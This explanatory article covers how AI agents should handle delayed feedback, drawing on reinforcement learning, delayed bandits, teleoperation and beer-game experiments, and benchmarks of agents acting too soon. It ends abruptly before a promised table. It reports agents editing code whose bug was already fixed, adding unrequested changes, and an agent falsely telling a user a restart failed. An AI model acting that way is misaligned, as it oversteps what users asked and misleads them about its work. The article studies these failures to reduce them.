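# Teaching AI agents when to wait instead of act under delayed feedback

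## What waiting means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sees the result. In many agents today, a language model chooses the actions, and the software around it, called a harness, gives it tools, runs its actions and returns the results. Such an agent might repair a server, order stock for a shop or book a delivery. In all of these jobs, the result of an action can arrive long after the action, and it is often best to do nothing in the meantime. Agents frequently check, retry or intervene again instead, and sometimes they spoil a job that was going well. Teaching an agent to wait means teaching it to recognise when its last action still needs time, leave things alone and check again later.

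### The loop and the clock

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and error. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, 2018) describes its basic loop as acting, observing, choosing the next action and learning. The paper illustrates this loop with an imaginary task called Hallway World, in which an agent moves up a corridor and must turn left through an opening to reach the exit. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, after which the agent gets its score. Rewards are the numbers that make up the score. The agent loses one point for hitting a wall, and when it reaches the exit it receives a penalty that grows with the time taken. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that the agent uses to pick its next action. The best policy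 in Hallway World is to keep moving up, watch the wall, and turn as soon as the opening appears.

Designers usually also set a step limit and a discount factor. The step limit is the largest number of actions an episode allows, so an agent that never reaches its goal can't run forever. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step it lies in the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, which Travnik and colleagues used in one of their robot experiments, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.35 now if it is ten steps ahead and about 0.005 if it is fifty steps ahead. If every action counts as one step, fifty short checks therefore reduce the present value of a later reward much more than one long wait does.

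Delayed feedback is information about an action's result that arrives some time after the action. Most reinforcement learning software ignores this delay, because it takes the agent's action and returns the new state of the world immediately. That works for backgammon, where the board doesn't change until somebody moves. Travnik and colleagues call such environments synchronous. In an asynchronous environment, the world keeps changing while the agent computes. They were concerned about agents reacting too slowly. In one experiment, a robot arm descended towards an egg, and the agent had to stop it when a person pressed a button. An agent that finished its learning step before acting failed to stop in time more than four times as often as one that acted first and learned afterwards. But in an asynchronous environment, a task can also finish without further action if the agent waits.

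### A restart that takes 45 seconds

In *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, an agent restarts a database service in a simulated computer cluster. The restart takes 45 seconds on average, and the paper's model of its duration implies that it typically varies by about ten seconds either way. It is slow because the system must shut down and replace the parts of the service one after another to keep the data consistent. The command is non-blocking, so the agent can do other things while the restart runs in the background. If the agent checks the status, it sees only "pending" until the restart is done, with no indication of progress.

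One mistake is constant polling, which means repeatedly checking whether something has happened. For a language model, every check requires another round of computation and adds another line to the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. She et al. argue that a window full of identical "pending" lines degrades the model's reasoning. Polling can also use up an agent's step limit. An agent that checks every two seconds and has a limit of twenty steps runs out after 40 seconds, and the episode counts as a failure even though the database would have been ready about five seconds later.

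Restarting again does more damage, because the first restart was working and the second starts the sequence of shutdowns and replacements over. An agent that repeats this every thirty seconds may never see the database come up, and each "pending" will look like new evidence that the service needs another restart. This tendency to act when doing nothing would be better is called action bias, and researchers now test language models for it.

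The remaining mistake is to give up. The agent checks once after ten seconds, finds the restart incomplete and tells its user that the restart failed. The report is false, and the user may act on it.

The agent should take a wait action, which is a deliberate choice to leave the environment alone for a stated time or until a stated event. It might sleep for 55 seconds, check once, and sleep for another 15 if the status is still "pending". It also needs a limit on how long it waits. A restart that usually takes 45 seconds and is unfinished after three minutes has probably gone wrong, and an agent that keeps sleeping is showing passivity, the error of waiting or holding back when action is needed.

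She and colleagues put the trade-off into a single score, in which lower is better:

score = number of checks × exp(delay in noticing ÷ true duration)

Suppose the restart takes exactly 45 seconds. An agent that sleeps for 55 seconds and checks once scores about 1.2, where lower is better. An agent that sleeps for 90 seconds, twice as long as it needed to, scores about 2.7. One that checks every five seconds notices completion at once but scores 9. Oversleeping therefore scores much better than checking constantly, but that ranking depends on the formula. If every second without the database did a hospital serious harm and checks used almost no resources, frequent checking would be better.

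A developer could also have the harness hold back its reply until the restart is complete, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether to wait. She et al. object that this ties the agent to the pace of the task and leaves developers to write and maintain a rule for each case. Holding the reply is still sensible for a single 45-second restart, but the objection is stronger when the agent has other work to do in the meantime or when nobody can say in advance how to tell that the task is finished.

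### Four ways of doing nothing

An agent sends no commands to the database while it waits, but it also sends none after it has declined the job, asked somebody a question or quit. Waiting differs from these in what the agent plans to do next.

An agent is waiting when it expects something to change and plans to check again. This differs from abstaining, which means ending a task without making the requested change because none is warranted. Suppose a user asks an agent to restart a database because of an outage alarm, and the agent finds that the alarm is an hour old and the database is healthy. The agent should tell the user this and not restart the database, and it has no reason to check again later.

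An agent should ask a person when it lacks permission or a fact that only a person has. For example, a restart might cut off customers in the middle of paying, and the owner should decide whether that is acceptable tonight. Asking is itself an action with delayed feedback, since the owner may take an hour to reply, so the agent will often have to wait as well. It can also poll the owner by sending a reminder every two minutes, but this is likely to annoy them.

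Stopping ends the episode, whatever state the work is in. It is correct once the status is "done" and premature while the status is "pending". A test that records only whether the agent issued another command gives the same score to an agent that is waiting and one that has abandoned the restart halfway.

### Late results and late explanations

The restart involves the simpler of two kinds of delay. At twenty seconds the result does not exist yet, so neither reasoning nor checking can reveal it. Once it exists, both the result and its cause are clear. A parcel delivery involves the same kind of delay. The agent needs a reasonable estimate of how long the process takes and a way to wait that long.

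In the other kind, information arrives all along, but the agent can connect it to a cause only later. Suppose an agent runs a wholesale business and raises its prices in March. A café that used to order 40 cases a month then orders 38, 41, 36 and 33. The agent has the April figure in April, but that figure could easily be due to chance. By the time the decline is unmistakable, the agent has also changed its delivery company and a competitor has opened nearby. Working out which earlier decision caused a later result is called credit assignment, and waiting longer does not solve it by itself. The agent also needs records of what it did and when, and some idea of what the café would have ordered at the old price. It will get no "done" message at the end of the wait, but it may still have good reason to wait, since another price change in April would make the effect of the March one harder to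 judge.

### Operators who waited and managers who reordered

People ran into these problems long before software agents did. In the 1960s, engineers wanted to control robot arms at great distances, including in space, but a signal sent to the Moon and back through a relay satellite took five or six seconds. Haugo (2018), in *Working From Home*, a history of displays for remote robots, compares the difficulty to adjusting a shower when the water takes a few seconds to change temperature. Someone who keeps turning the knob until the water feels right has already turned it too far, and then overcorrects in the other direction.

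Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied how a delay between an operator's hand control and a simple gripper affected simple and complex tasks. The gripper could move along two axes and grasp. Most operators spontaneously adopted a strategy Ferrell called "move-and-wait". They made a movement without feedback, paused for the length of the delay, saw where the gripper had ended up and moved again. They were so consistent that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take from data collected without any delay. Each pause adds roughly one delay, so a task that normally takes ten seconds and requires five pauses will take about 27 seconds with a 3.5-second delay. Ferrell showed that such work was slow but possible. People had previously supposed that delay would make it impossible, according to McCandlish (1966) in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory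 Control of Remote Manipulation*.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the exercise with a more capable arm, delaying the operator's television picture by 3.5 seconds with two video recorders that shared one tape. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. All of them used the same strategy of moving and then waiting, without instruction and without having heard of the earlier work. Their first moves were too large, but they corrected this with practice. They crossed open space in large moves and made many small ones, each with its own pause, where the task required precision. Holding still during a pause also took skill, because even breathing could shift the hand control.

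Time pressure can also keep people from waiting. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, subjects steered a robot arm along a path, and in early trials they developed a similar habit of moving and pausing. To prevent this, the experimenters imposed a time limit and set the pace. Designers can accidentally do the same to a software agent by setting a tight step limit.

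People managing stock did much worse than the operators. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a well-known journal article in 1989, reports an experiment with the "beer game". Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each fills orders from the player or customers below and orders more beer from the player above, except the factory, which brews its own. The new beer arrives weeks later. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar a week. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when demand rises to eight and stays there. Sterman told the players that the game would last fifty weeks but stopped it at about 36, so that they would not change their strategy as the end approached. The analysis covers 44 people in eleven games.

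That one small step in demand produced enormous swings. Factory orders climbed to a peak of 32 cases a week on average, and shortages turned into gluts. Teams spent ten times as much as a simple ordering rule, with well-chosen settings and no extra information, would have cost them. Sterman found that a rule of the same form described most players well:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods already on order)

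Here α is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. For example, a player might have a target of 20 cases, 8 in stock, 12 on order, expected demand of 4 and an α of 1. This player orders 4 cases if β is 1, but 16 if β is 0, and in the second case orders about as many again the next week because nothing has arrived yet. The average β in the experiment was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took more than two-thirds of the goods on order into account. Sterman compares ignoring those goods to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because you are still hungry. An AI agent follows the same rule when it restarts a database again because the database is still down.

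The best settings Sterman found had both α and β equal to 1. A player who counts everything already on the way (β = 1) can safely correct the entire shortfall at once (α = 1). This suggests that the players needed to keep better track of what they had already ordered, rather than act more cautiously.

When asked afterwards to sketch customer demand, most players drew a wave, with peaks anywhere from 12 to 40 cases, and many were shocked to learn that demand had been almost flat. They blamed customers for swings that their own orders had caused, so they failed at credit assignment as well as at waiting. Better information about customers does not remove the problem. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told all players the distribution of demand in advance, and orders still swung more widely further up the supply chain.

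Sterman thinks managers in real firms probably have trouble because they cannot see their competitors' outstanding orders, and doubts that they simply forget their own. Similarly, two agents managing the same database could each restart it without knowing that the other just had.

The experiments differ in too many ways to show why the operators learned to wait when most of the players did not, but waiting was easier for the operators to learn. Their delay was short and constant, nobody else was moving the gripper, and they could practise the same few movements dozens of times. The players faced a delay that varied with their suppliers' stock, and had one game of about 36 weeks in which to work out what was going on. An agent restarting a database is more like the operators, provided it can still see in its record of the episode that it issued the restart, and when.

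## Working out when waiting is better than acting

When a restart is still "pending" after thirty seconds, the agent has to decide whether to keep waiting or do something else. Much of the theory of decisions under delayed feedback is built on a model called the multi-armed bandit, in which waiting is never the better choice. That result depends on assumptions that don't hold in jobs such as repairing a server.

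### Slot machines that pay late

The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In each of T rounds, the learner pulls one of K arms and suffers that arm's loss, a number between 0 and 1. It finds out nothing about the arms it did not pull. Researchers first proposed the model for managing clinical trials, and businesses now use it to choose adverts and product recommendations, as Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021) note in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*. The usual measure of performance is regret:

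regret = total loss of the learner − total loss of the best single arm

Suppose an advertiser shows one of several adverts to each of 1,000 visitors and counts every visitor who doesn't click as a loss of 1. If showing the best advert every time would have led to a total loss of 900, and the learner's choices led to a loss of 930, the regret is 30. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

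In the delayed version, the learner sees the loss from round t only at round t + d. The next visitor arrives before the last one has decided whether to click, so the learner has to keep choosing adverts without that result. How much the delay worsens performance depends on how the losses are generated. In a stochastic bandit, each arm's losses come from a fixed probability distribution. In an adversarial bandit, the losses can follow any sequence, and a guarantee has to hold for every sequence. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds a term to the regret in stochastic problems and multiplies the regret in adversarial ones.

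Their bound for the stochastic case is

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over arms of (gap × most results outstanding)

An arm's gap is how much worse it does, on average, than the best arm. "Most results outstanding" is the largest number of that arm's results that the learner was ever waiting for at once, which cannot exceed the longest delay. If two arms succeed 70% and 50% of the time, the gap is 0.2, and a delay of 50 rounds adds at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 to the regret, whether the learner runs for a thousand rounds or a million.

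The method behind this bound takes an ordinary bandit algorithm, designed for instant feedback, and keeps a queue of results for each arm. When the algorithm selects an arm, it receives a stored result if there is one. Otherwise, the method actually pulls that arm every round until a result for it arrives. Any result from the arm will do, because they all come from the same distribution. The algorithm therefore runs as if there were no delay, and the extra regret comes only from the surplus pulls.

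In the adversarial case, an old result can't replace a new one because the losses may have changed. Joulani and colleagues extended an older method that handles a delay of d rounds by running d + 1 copies of the algorithm in rotation. If the delay is two rounds, the first copy plays rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, and always receives its last result before its next turn. But each copy learns from only a fraction of the rounds, so the whole learner improves more slowly throughout. This raises the regret from about √(KT), which the best algorithms achieve without delay, to about √((d+1)KT), so a delay of 24 rounds multiplies it by five.

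*Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) showed that the best achievable regret with a fixed delay is about √((K+d)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Joulani and colleagues had believed the multiplication was unavoidable, but they had not proved it for bandits. With 10 arms (K), 10,000 rounds (T) and a delay of 24 (d), the formula gives 583, compared with 1,581 for the rotating copies and 316 for instant feedback. A delay no longer than the number of arms increases regret by a factor of at most about 1.4.

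They used a single copy of EXP3, a standard algorithm that keeps a probability for each arm and updates it whenever a loss arrives. If feedback is delayed by d rounds and EXP3 learns slowly enough, no arm's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1 + 1/d in one round, or a factor of about 2.7 over d rounds. A learner whose results arrive 24 rounds late therefore still chooses roughly as it would with up-to-date results.

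Real delays vary, and a few results may never arrive in useful time. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, proved that

regret ≤ 4√(KT) + √(8 × total delay × log K)

where the total delay is the sum of the delays over all rounds. Their algorithm needs no advance knowledge of the delays. It counts how many results are outstanding, which it can always observe, and learns more cautiously as that count accumulates. A refined version stops counting a result that has been outstanding for too long, so that a handful of extreme delays cannot slow down everything else, although it still uses the result if it eventually turns up.

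### Why a bandit learner never pauses

All of these algorithms keep pulling arms while they wait for results because the learner must pull an arm in every round. Waiting would not help the learner anyway, because a pull incurs only that arm's loss and doesn't affect what the arms do later. Each result also eventually comes back labelled with the round that produced it. A designer could add a "wait" arm with a fixed loss, but regret compares the learner with the best single arm, so "wait" would matter only if it were the best choice in every round.

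The queue method, which pulls the same arm repeatedly until a result arrives, is fine for adverts but can transfer badly to other tasks. An agent using it on the database from the previous section would restart the database every round, so the database would never come up.

Waiting becomes valuable when actions use up resources, change the state of the world, or have effects that overlap so that the agent can't tell which action caused what. A needless second restart, for example, has all three problems.

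### Holding an action until its effects are clear

Bandit theory has methods for learning from actions whose effects overlap. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe a setting they call composite anonymous feedback, in which the loss from each action is spread over the round when the learner takes it and the next d rounds. In each round, the learner sees only the sum of the losses due in that round, not how much each action contributed. One of their examples is an advertising campaign that runs on radio, television and the web at the same time, where the manager sees only the change in total sales.

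The wholesaler from the previous section has the same problem. Suppose each month's price affects orders in that month and the next two, so d is 2. April's orders then depend on the prices from February, March and April. A wholesaler who changes the price every month will never see a month's orders that depend on only one price.

The remedy is a wrapper, a procedure that runs an ordinary bandit algorithm and controls the feedback it receives. The wrapper holds each action for at least 2d + 1 rounds, which is five months here. It ignores the first two months, which still contain effects of the old price, and adds up the losses from the next three, which reflect only the new price. It then divides the total by five and passes the result to the inner algorithm as if it came from a single pull. Dividing by five keeps the number between 0 and 1, as the inner algorithm requires, because the three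 months can include parts of the losses from five monthly decisions, each worth at most 1 in total.

In an adversarial problem with fixed blocks, the heaviest losses could always fall in the opening rounds that the wrapper ignores. The wrapper therefore ends its blocks at random. It tosses a biased coin every round and ends a block only when heads follows at least 2d tails in a row. With the recommended bias and d = 2, a block lasts about twelve rounds on average, more than twice the minimum of five. A wholesaler whose customers aren't adversarial could probably use fixed blocks of five months.

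The table gives the lowest achievable regret in each setting, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 24.

| Feedback | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | √(KT) | 316 |
| Delayed, each loss labelled with its round | √((K+d)T) | 583 |
| Delayed, losses spread out and added together | √((d+1)KT) | 1,581 |

Most of the damage here comes from losing track of which action caused which loss, and comparatively little comes from the delay itself. Keeping good records therefore gives an agent an advantage, but records can't help when the effects of different actions arrive mixed together. The values show only how regret grows. The proven bound for the last row includes a constant of 28, which would put it above 10,000 at these settings, more than the learner could possibly lose.

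The wrapper also has to know d, the longest time an effect can last. The 2021 paper reports only a weaker guarantee for the case where d is unknown, with regret growing as T to the power of two-thirds rather than one-half. (It also replaces a 2018 conference version, whose wrapper was different and whose proof contained two errors.)

*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a coding agent that works through a series of software tasks, each taking from ten to more than 200 turns. At every turn, a learner chooses one of several ways to adjust the language model's internal activity, for instance to discourage it from acting too much. The learner receives only one total reward, when the task ends. If it keeps the same adjustment for the whole task, the total can be credited to that adjustment, and plain EXP3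 works without a wrapper because the tasks don't overlap.

The paper's own method switches adjustments within a task, guided by predictions of which will help, and it beat the one-adjustment-per-task baseline on two coding benchmarks. But it corrects those predictions using only tasks in which it happened to keep a single adjustment throughout, and it deliberately makes such tasks more likely. So even a learner that is free to switch at every turn has to keep one adjustment for a whole task some of the time to test its predictions.

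All of this assumes that the effects of separate actions can be added together. Two months of low prices may well have roughly the same effect as the two months' separate effects combined, but a second restart cancels the first. To handle cases like the restart, the model has to include the state of the world.

### Acting on an old picture

A Markov decision process describes a world in terms of its states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action. In a delayed Markov decision process, the agent at step t sees the state from step t − d and has to choose an action without seeing the current state.

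*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) distinguishes three possible sources of the lag: a delay in seeing the state, a delay in choosing an action and a delay before the action takes effect. A status page that refreshes once a minute causes the first. The robot that finished learning before it stopped for the egg had the second, and a 45-second restart is an example of the third. For planning, the first and third are much the same, because in both cases the agent has issued commands whose results it hasn't seen.

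*Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Walsh, Nouri and colleagues, 2007; published in a journal in 2009 as *Learning and planning in environments with delayed feedback*) compares several ways to cope with a constant, known delay of d steps. The simplest is the "wait agent", which takes an action, waits d steps until the state it sees is the present one, and then takes whatever action would be best if there were no delay. Ferrell's operators adopted this move-and-wait strategy by themselves. It is safe as long as nothing changes during the pause, but it allows only one action every d + 1 steps, so with a delay of five steps a job takes roughly six times as long.

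Another option is to ignore the delay and treat the old state as current. This can work if each action changes very little, but otherwise the agent keeps correcting errors it has already corrected, like someone who keeps turning up the heat on a shower that is slow to warm. A 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, warns that acting on stale information can make performance significantly worse in systems that change quickly.

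An agent can solve the delayed problem exactly by planning with the last state it saw plus every action it has taken since. In Sterman's beer game, those actions were the orders still on the way. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) describes this standard construction, which turns the delayed problem into an ordinary one without losing the best policy.

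The number of combinations of last observed state and recent actions grows quickly with the delay. With 100 states and four actions, a delay of five steps gives about 100,000 combinations, and a delay of ten gives about 100 million. Walsh and colleagues proved that some problems need a representation that grows exponentially with the delay. They also proved that planning under constant delay is NP-hard in general, so we shouldn't expect a fast method that always works.

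Their practical alternative, Model Based Simulation, predicts the present state and acts on the prediction. It starts from the last state the agent saw, applies the most likely outcome of each action taken since, and chooses the best action for the resulting state. If actions always have the same outcome, the prediction is exact and the delay hurts the agent only at the very start.

The experiment used a small W-shaped maze with the exit at the top of the middle branch, and each step took one point off the score. The wait agent did well but fell short of the best possible score whenever there was a delay. The prediction agent quickly reached the best score at every delay tested. The learners that ignored the delay had trouble detecting when they were under the exit, and at longer delays even the best of them did worse than an agent moving at random. When moves went in the intended direction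 only 70% of the time, the prediction agent still did best, followed by the wait agent and then the learners that ignored the delay.

Prediction works better than waiting in the maze because the wait agent loses a point per step to learn something it could have predicted. If "up" nearly always moves the agent up, waiting to see the result adds almost no information. Waiting is even worse in other tasks. In one, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the agent can't wait because the car keeps rolling. In another, the agent crosses a field with puddles that carry heavy penalties, and the wait agent did badly at long delays because it stood in the puddles while waiting for observations. An agent that pauses halfway through moving a customer's data might also do harm by waiting.

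A good predictor still waits sometimes. Suppose an agent restarts a database and, twenty seconds later, predicts that the database is still restarting and will probably be ready in 25 seconds. The best action is to leave it alone. Unlike the wait agent, which pauses after every action because it can't see the present state, a predictor pauses only when a change needs time to finish, and can otherwise get on with something else.

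The prediction does have to be reliable. Walsh and colleagues proved a limit on the loss in value when each action has its most likely outcome with probability at least 1 − δ:

loss ≤ γ × δ × largest reward ÷ (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.9 times the largest reward available in one step, against a possible total of ten times that reward. At δ = 0.3, as in the slippery maze, the limit is 27 times the largest reward, which guarantees nothing. Prediction worked well there anyway, but an agent can't count on that.

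When a single best guess is too risky, the agent can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible present state. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) extends this to delays that vary, where a newer observation can arrive before an older one. Agents trained on a wide range of delays did better when the delays in testing were shorter, and only slightly worse when they were longer.

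Standard reinforcement learning algorithms do not make these corrections by themselves, according to *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026), and researchers usually add a history of past actions, a policy with memory or a predictive model. A language-model agent already has the history if the harness keeps earlier commands and their times in its context. Another approach, used by Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) in *Let it Cook*, is to train the agent to choose its pauses directly. Each wait commits the agent to a set number of steps without looking.

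### The break-even point

A belief about the present still has to lead to a decision. A small example is enough to show how the costs trade off.

An agent has just applied a fix that works with probability p, but it won't know whether the fix worked until D steps have passed. It can apply a second fix now, or wait D steps and apply it only if the first has failed. The second fix always works after D steps, but applying it incurs a penalty c, plus harm h if the first fix had worked. Each step the problem remains unsolved adds a penalty w.

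| | First fix worked (probability p) | First fix failed (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | D·w + c + h | D·w + c |
| Wait, then act if needed | D·w | 2·D·w + c |

If the first fix worked, waiting saves c + h. If it failed, waiting costs another D steps of an unsolved problem. Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − p) · D · w < p · (c + h)

Suppose p = 0.7, D = 10, c = 1 and h = 4. The left side is then 3w and the right side is 3.5, so the break-even value of w is about 1.17. If the problem costs 1 per step, waiting is better, with an expected cost of 13.3 compared with 13.8 for acting. If it costs 2 per step, acting is better, with an expected cost of 23.8 compared with 26.3 for waiting.

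The next table shows the break-even value of w for other values of p and D, with c and h unchanged. The agent should wait if w is below the value shown.

| Chance the first fix worked | D = 5 | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 4.50 | 2.25 |

Longer delays make waiting less attractive, because the agent discovers a failure later and the problem continues in the meantime. The reasons to wait are confidence in the first fix and the damage, h, that a second one could do. In a slow process, h is often large because there is more work to ruin, and that may be why people tell agents to be patient when delays are long.

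The break-even cost is most sensitive to p, the chance that the first fix worked, when p is high. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 nearly quadruples it. An agent that believes its fixes work 90% of the time, when they actually work 50% of the time, will tolerate problems up to nine times as costly as it should. If c and h are both zero, the right side is zero and the agent should never wait while the problem costs anything, which is how a bandit learner behaves.

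### What the formula leaves out

The example assumes that the second fix always works, which strongly favours acting. If the agent would only repeat the same restart, the second attempt has no better chance of working than the first. An agent should use the formula only when it has a different fix in mind or a reason to think a second try would go better.

The example also treats h as fixed, however urgent the problem is. In a restart, the main harm of interfering may be lost time, which does more harm when the problem is urgent. Suppose the first repair is halfway through, and the agent could switch to a free and perfectly dependable repair that takes equally long but has to start from scratch. Switching saves half the repair time if the first repair was going to fail and wastes half if it was going to succeed. The agent should therefore wait if the first repair is more likely than not to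 succeed. This holds for any value of w, so learning that the outage is an emergency gives the agent no reason to switch.

Early evidence can also make waiting worthwhile for more serious problems. In the example, the agent learns nothing until step D. If a log entry would reliably reveal a failure after three steps, the agent would only need to wait that long before deciding, so the 10 on the left side would become 3 and the break-even cost would rise from 1.17 to 3.89. An early check that takes little effort can therefore justify waiting through a problem with more than three times the cost. The formula also leaves out the value of what the agent learns. An agent that applies both fixes at once will not know which to use next time, and for a fault that recurs every week, this could matter more than the cost of one incident. The formula omits discounting and step limits too, and either can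 change the answer.

Finally, most processes don't finish at a known step D, so the longer an agent waits without a result, the more likely it is that the process has failed. Suppose a database restart succeeds 90% of the time, and that the durations of successful restarts follow a bell curve with a mean of 45 seconds and a standard deviation of ten seconds. If the status is still "pending" at 45 seconds, the chance that the restart will succeed is still 82%. It falls to 59% at 55 seconds, 17% at 65 seconds, and about 1% at 75 seconds. An agent that was right to wait at 45 seconds should therefore have moved on by 75 seconds.

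## Testing whether an agent acts too soon

An agent that restarts a database too early may have misjudged just one slow restart. To show that it has an action bias, a tester needs many situations in which doing nothing is clearly right. The tester also needs similar situations in which the agent should act, because otherwise an agent that never did anything would get a perfect score. Researchers have built tests like this for software repair and for office tasks such as booking flights. Most measure abstention, where the agent should never act, so they cover only part of what waiting requires.

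### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested agents on out-of-date bug reports. Such reports are common. In earlier research they cite, duplicates made up as much as 49% of all reports. An agent that handles reports without supervision will regularly receive reports of bugs that a programmer has already fixed, and it should confirm the fix and leave the code alone.

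The FixedBench benchmark consists of 200 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. In each task, the researchers applied the correct fix first and then gave the agent the original bug report. The agent could add tests, comments or documentation, but any other change to the code counted as a failure. Memorising the fix during training gave a model no advantage, because the fix was already in place.

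The agents tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, each running in its own developer's harness. They made unwanted edits in 35 to 65% of cases, even with working software and a project history in which the latest entry was the fix. Without either of those, Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 50% of cases instead of 65%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 52.5% instead of 60.5%. When the project already contained a test they could run to confirm that the bug was gone, their rates of correctly leaving the code alone rose to 72.7% and 70%, but both still edited working code more than a quarter of the time.

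Many of the edits had little to do with the report. Of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs, 87% included a fix for a similar problem the user hadn't mentioned, and 47% included a change that didn't affect what the program did.

### Telling the agent that it may do nothing

Gloaguen and colleagues repeated the test with four prompts. The table shows how often each agent correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
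|---|---|---|
| The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

GPT-5.4 mini's score on the same 200 tasks varies by 52 percentage points depending on the prompt, so a figure for an agent's action bias means little without the prompt. Telling the agent to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Both improved a great deal when the prompt also made clear that changing nothing was acceptable. With that prompt, their success rates on the ordinary versions of the tasks, which have real bugs to fix, stayed about the same or rose slightly.

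More reasoning had little effect on how often GPT-5.4 mini correctly abstained. The rate rose from 61.5% to 65.8% across four reasoning settings, from low to extra high, with a margin of error of about seven points on each figure.

To see where the failures came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. With the bug report alone, the agent made unwanted edits in 35% of runs. It recognised that the bug was gone in 26% of those runs, compared with 91% of the runs where it left the code alone. This means that in about 26% of all runs the agent edited the code without noticing that the bug was gone, and in about 9% it noticed and edited the code anyway.

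When instructed to reproduce the bug, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that it was gone in 79.5% of runs, up from 68%, but left the code alone no more often than before. With explicit permission to change nothing, it recognised the fix about as often (81%) and left the code alone in 80.5% of runs. An agent may therefore need explicit permission to make no changes as well as an instruction to check whether the bug still exists. The percentages are approximate because human reviewers disagreed with about a fifth of the labels that GPT-5.4 assigned.

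### Code that is only half fixed

The best prompt has a serious drawback. For 150 tasks, the researchers replaced the correct fix with a faulty one written by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano. The bug was still there, so the agent should have repaired it. The next table shows how often the agents left the code alone after the correct fix and after the faulty one. A good agent would score high in the first column and low in the second.

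| Agent and prompt | Code fully fixed | Code half fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report alone | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, with permission to change nothing | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report alone | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with permission to change nothing | 88.5% | 93.6% |

In every row, the agent left broken code alone at least as often as it left working code alone. The permission made the agents less willing to edit either kind of code and no better at telling them apart. The two columns use different sets of tasks, and the half-fixed tasks are probably harder because a weaker model had already failed at them. But the faulty fix clearly lowered the success rate too. On the same 150 bugs, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 27% of cases without the faulty fix, 9% with it, and 6% when the agent also had the permission.

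The agents could usually tell an untouched bug from a fixed one, since they repaired 61 to 73% of the untouched bugs. The half-fixed code may have misled them because it looked as if someone had already dealt with the bug. Sonnet 4.6 checked the project's history in 64% of its correct abstentions and only 31% of its failures, but a recent change labeled as a fix looks much the same whether or not it works.

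A database twenty seconds into a restart is in an intermediate state, so the agent has to tell whether the restart is still working or has stalled. Telling the agent to be patient may prevent some needless second restarts, but it may also leave more databases down after their restarts stall.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores both kinds of error together: acting when the agent should not, and failing to act when it should. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments, with tools for things like email, payments and files. Each pair has one task the agent should do and one it should not.

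Each pair starts with a request from an existing benchmark. A language model rewrites the request as a complete task and plans the tool calls needed to carry it out, and the software runs the plan to check that it works. The model then changes exactly one thing, in the user's instruction, the data or the tools, so that going ahead would be wrong. A model from a different company checks the results. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94 to 98% of them well designed.

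To pass the second half, the agent must avoid the critical action, such as sending the email, and either say that it is declining or ask the user a question. It passes the pair only if it passes both halves. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

The eight scenarios appear below. The last column is the share of pairs passed, averaged over the 17 models in the study.

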